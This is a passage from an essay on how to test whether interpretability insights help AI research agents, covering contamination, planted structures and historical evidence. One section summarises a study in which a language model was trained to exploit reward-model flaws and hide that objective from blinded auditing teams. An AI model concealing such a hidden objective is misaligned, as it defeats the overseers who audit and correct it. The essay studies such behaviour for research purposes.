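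Proposing a new target or a new formula is harder. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors graded the results as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. An agent built on a different model failed on one of the questions in much the same way.

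Two of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe would distort a five-arm experiment. The agents spent less than half of their budget, so equal limits would not guarantee equal effort. They also dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. If an agent like this fails to find the Othello labels without the insight, it may have given up when a more persistent search might have succeeded. The organisers should compare what the agents in each arm spent and require a minimum number of trials.

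A replay also measures what today's agents can find, so it is more useful for deciding whether to fund further mechanistic research than for judging a discovery made in 2023.

### What if the agent already knows the answer?

The most serious problem with replays is that the agent's training data may include the discovery. The Othello result has been public since 2023, and an agent that remembers it will try the new labels immediately, whichever arm of the trial it is in. This biases the trial against the insight, because teams that are supposed to lack it would already have it, and the organisers would conclude that search alone was enough.

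An agent with web access can also look up the answer during the run. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes that part of research agents' high benchmark scores comes from answers they find online, and recommends restricting all agents to the same closed collection of documents. This restriction doesn't address answers the agent has already seen in training.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of memory by comparing how agents did on findings published before and after two models' training data ended. If the agents were remembering, they should have done better on the older findings. Among tasks of similar difficulty, they did not consistently do so. But each comparison had only one to eight tasks on each side, so only a very large effect would have been detectable.

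One remedy is to use a model whose training data ends before the discovery. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to pretend it is 2022 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. Researchers have built several models trained only on old text to study history. The largest include Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested models of this kind on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that they generally kept to their cut-off dates, but the test couldn't rule out leaks.

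A model whose training data stops in 1930 can't train a probe, so replaying the Othello discovery would need an agent with today's research skills and no text from after 2022. Much of what makes current agents good at research may come from recent data, so an agent trained this way might fail for reasons unrelated to the missing insight.

Unpublished fixes avoid this trade-off because the agent can be as recent as one likes. The two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment were not public when the agents worked on them. A team with a new insight about a probe could likewise delay publication for a few weeks, give the insight to half the agents and compare the results. Kirgis and colleagues had to rely on graders who knew that an AI had written the papers and who may have preferred their own approach. A trial with probes wouldn't need graders, because a held-out score can't be biased in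 that way. The main limitation is the supply of insights. Each one works only until it becomes public, and those from teams willing to take part may not be typical.

Researchers could also plant the structure themselves by training small models to store one property as the agreement of two others, as Othello-GPT stores colour, with the two chosen at random for each model. A linear probe for the property would fail until the team divided its data in the right way. No agent could have read the answer, because it would not have existed before the experiment. Researchers could make as many models as the sample size requires. A true note about one model would serve as a false note about another, so true and false notes would match in style and plausibility.

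With planted structures, though, the designers decide in advance how valuable the insight will be. If the data can be divided in 20 ways and the search list contains ten of them, search alone can succeed in at most half of the runs, however good the agents are. Experiments with planted structures can measure how well agents use a true note and how much a false one harms them. To learn how often a real insight lies outside a real team's list, we need the unpublished fixes.

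### Blinded teams with different access

An earlier study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), compared groups of human researchers who worked on the same model with different resources. Marks and colleagues had one team train a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who were not told the objective, then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. They could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

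According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams identified the hidden objective, but their success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

As in this experiment, the organisers of a trial of insight should plant the right answer, so that they know it, and keep it from the investigators. The comparison between teams is much weaker evidence, because only one team lacked the data. If exactly one of four teams fails, and each is equally likely to, it will be the team without the data a quarter of the time by chance. That team may also have been less skilled.

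Having access to training data is also different from having a mechanistic insight. A team can search training data, so the result suggests that a larger search space helped, which is little evidence for the value of mechanistic understanding. A test of insight would give all the teams the same data and tools, but give only some of them a finding about how the model represents its objective. Discovering a hidden objective also differs from improving a probe, so the result doesn't show whether a sweep could have found the same probe or steering vector.

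### When only the historical record is left

A clean trial may be impossible once a discovery is public, so we may have to rely on what people did and wrote at the time. To judge whether a search would have found the improvement, the best historical evidence is a team that found it without the insight. Dated notes are the next best evidence, and the discoverers' later accounts are the weakest.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem to have been made only once because someone else was close behind and stopped on learning that they were too late. Suppose five other groups each have a 20% chance of finding a better probe within a year. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. But once the first team publishes, the others have no reason to continue, so the record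 contains a single discovery. The lack of a second discovery is therefore only weak evidence that the insight was necessary.

If a second team finds the same improvement by search, without having heard of the insight, that is strong evidence that the insight wasn't necessary. Informal talks and drafts can spread an idea months before anyone publishes it. Haoxing Du's observation about Go models matched the Othello finding, which is evidence that the field didn't depend on Nanda's study of one neuron. But Du may also have got there by thinking about what the model represents, so the observation isn't evidence that a blind search would have worked.

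Dated notes are better evidence of how a discovery happened than of whether it would have happened anyway. Nanda's notes on Othello-GPT, for example, support the source claim but don't show what a sweep would have found. Notes are more useful for judging what a search would have found when they include failed attempts, since a list of settings that a team tried without success records a real search. Records of failure can also help researchers choose new experiments. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a 2016 chemistry study in which a model trained on unpublished failed experiments chose better conditions for new ones than experienced chemists did.

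The same paper points out that published work contains the cleaned-up results of researchers' decisions but not the reasoning behind them. This is the main weakness of the discoverers' own accounts. A paper presents the insight first and the tool second because that order is easier to follow, and after a few months its authors may remember the work happening in that order too.

Even honest and recent accounts can be hard to interpret. OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) summarises the answers. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers working on the initial training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's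 coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. That researcher can report who suggested the change, but cannot know from memory whether a few more days of trial and error would have led to it.
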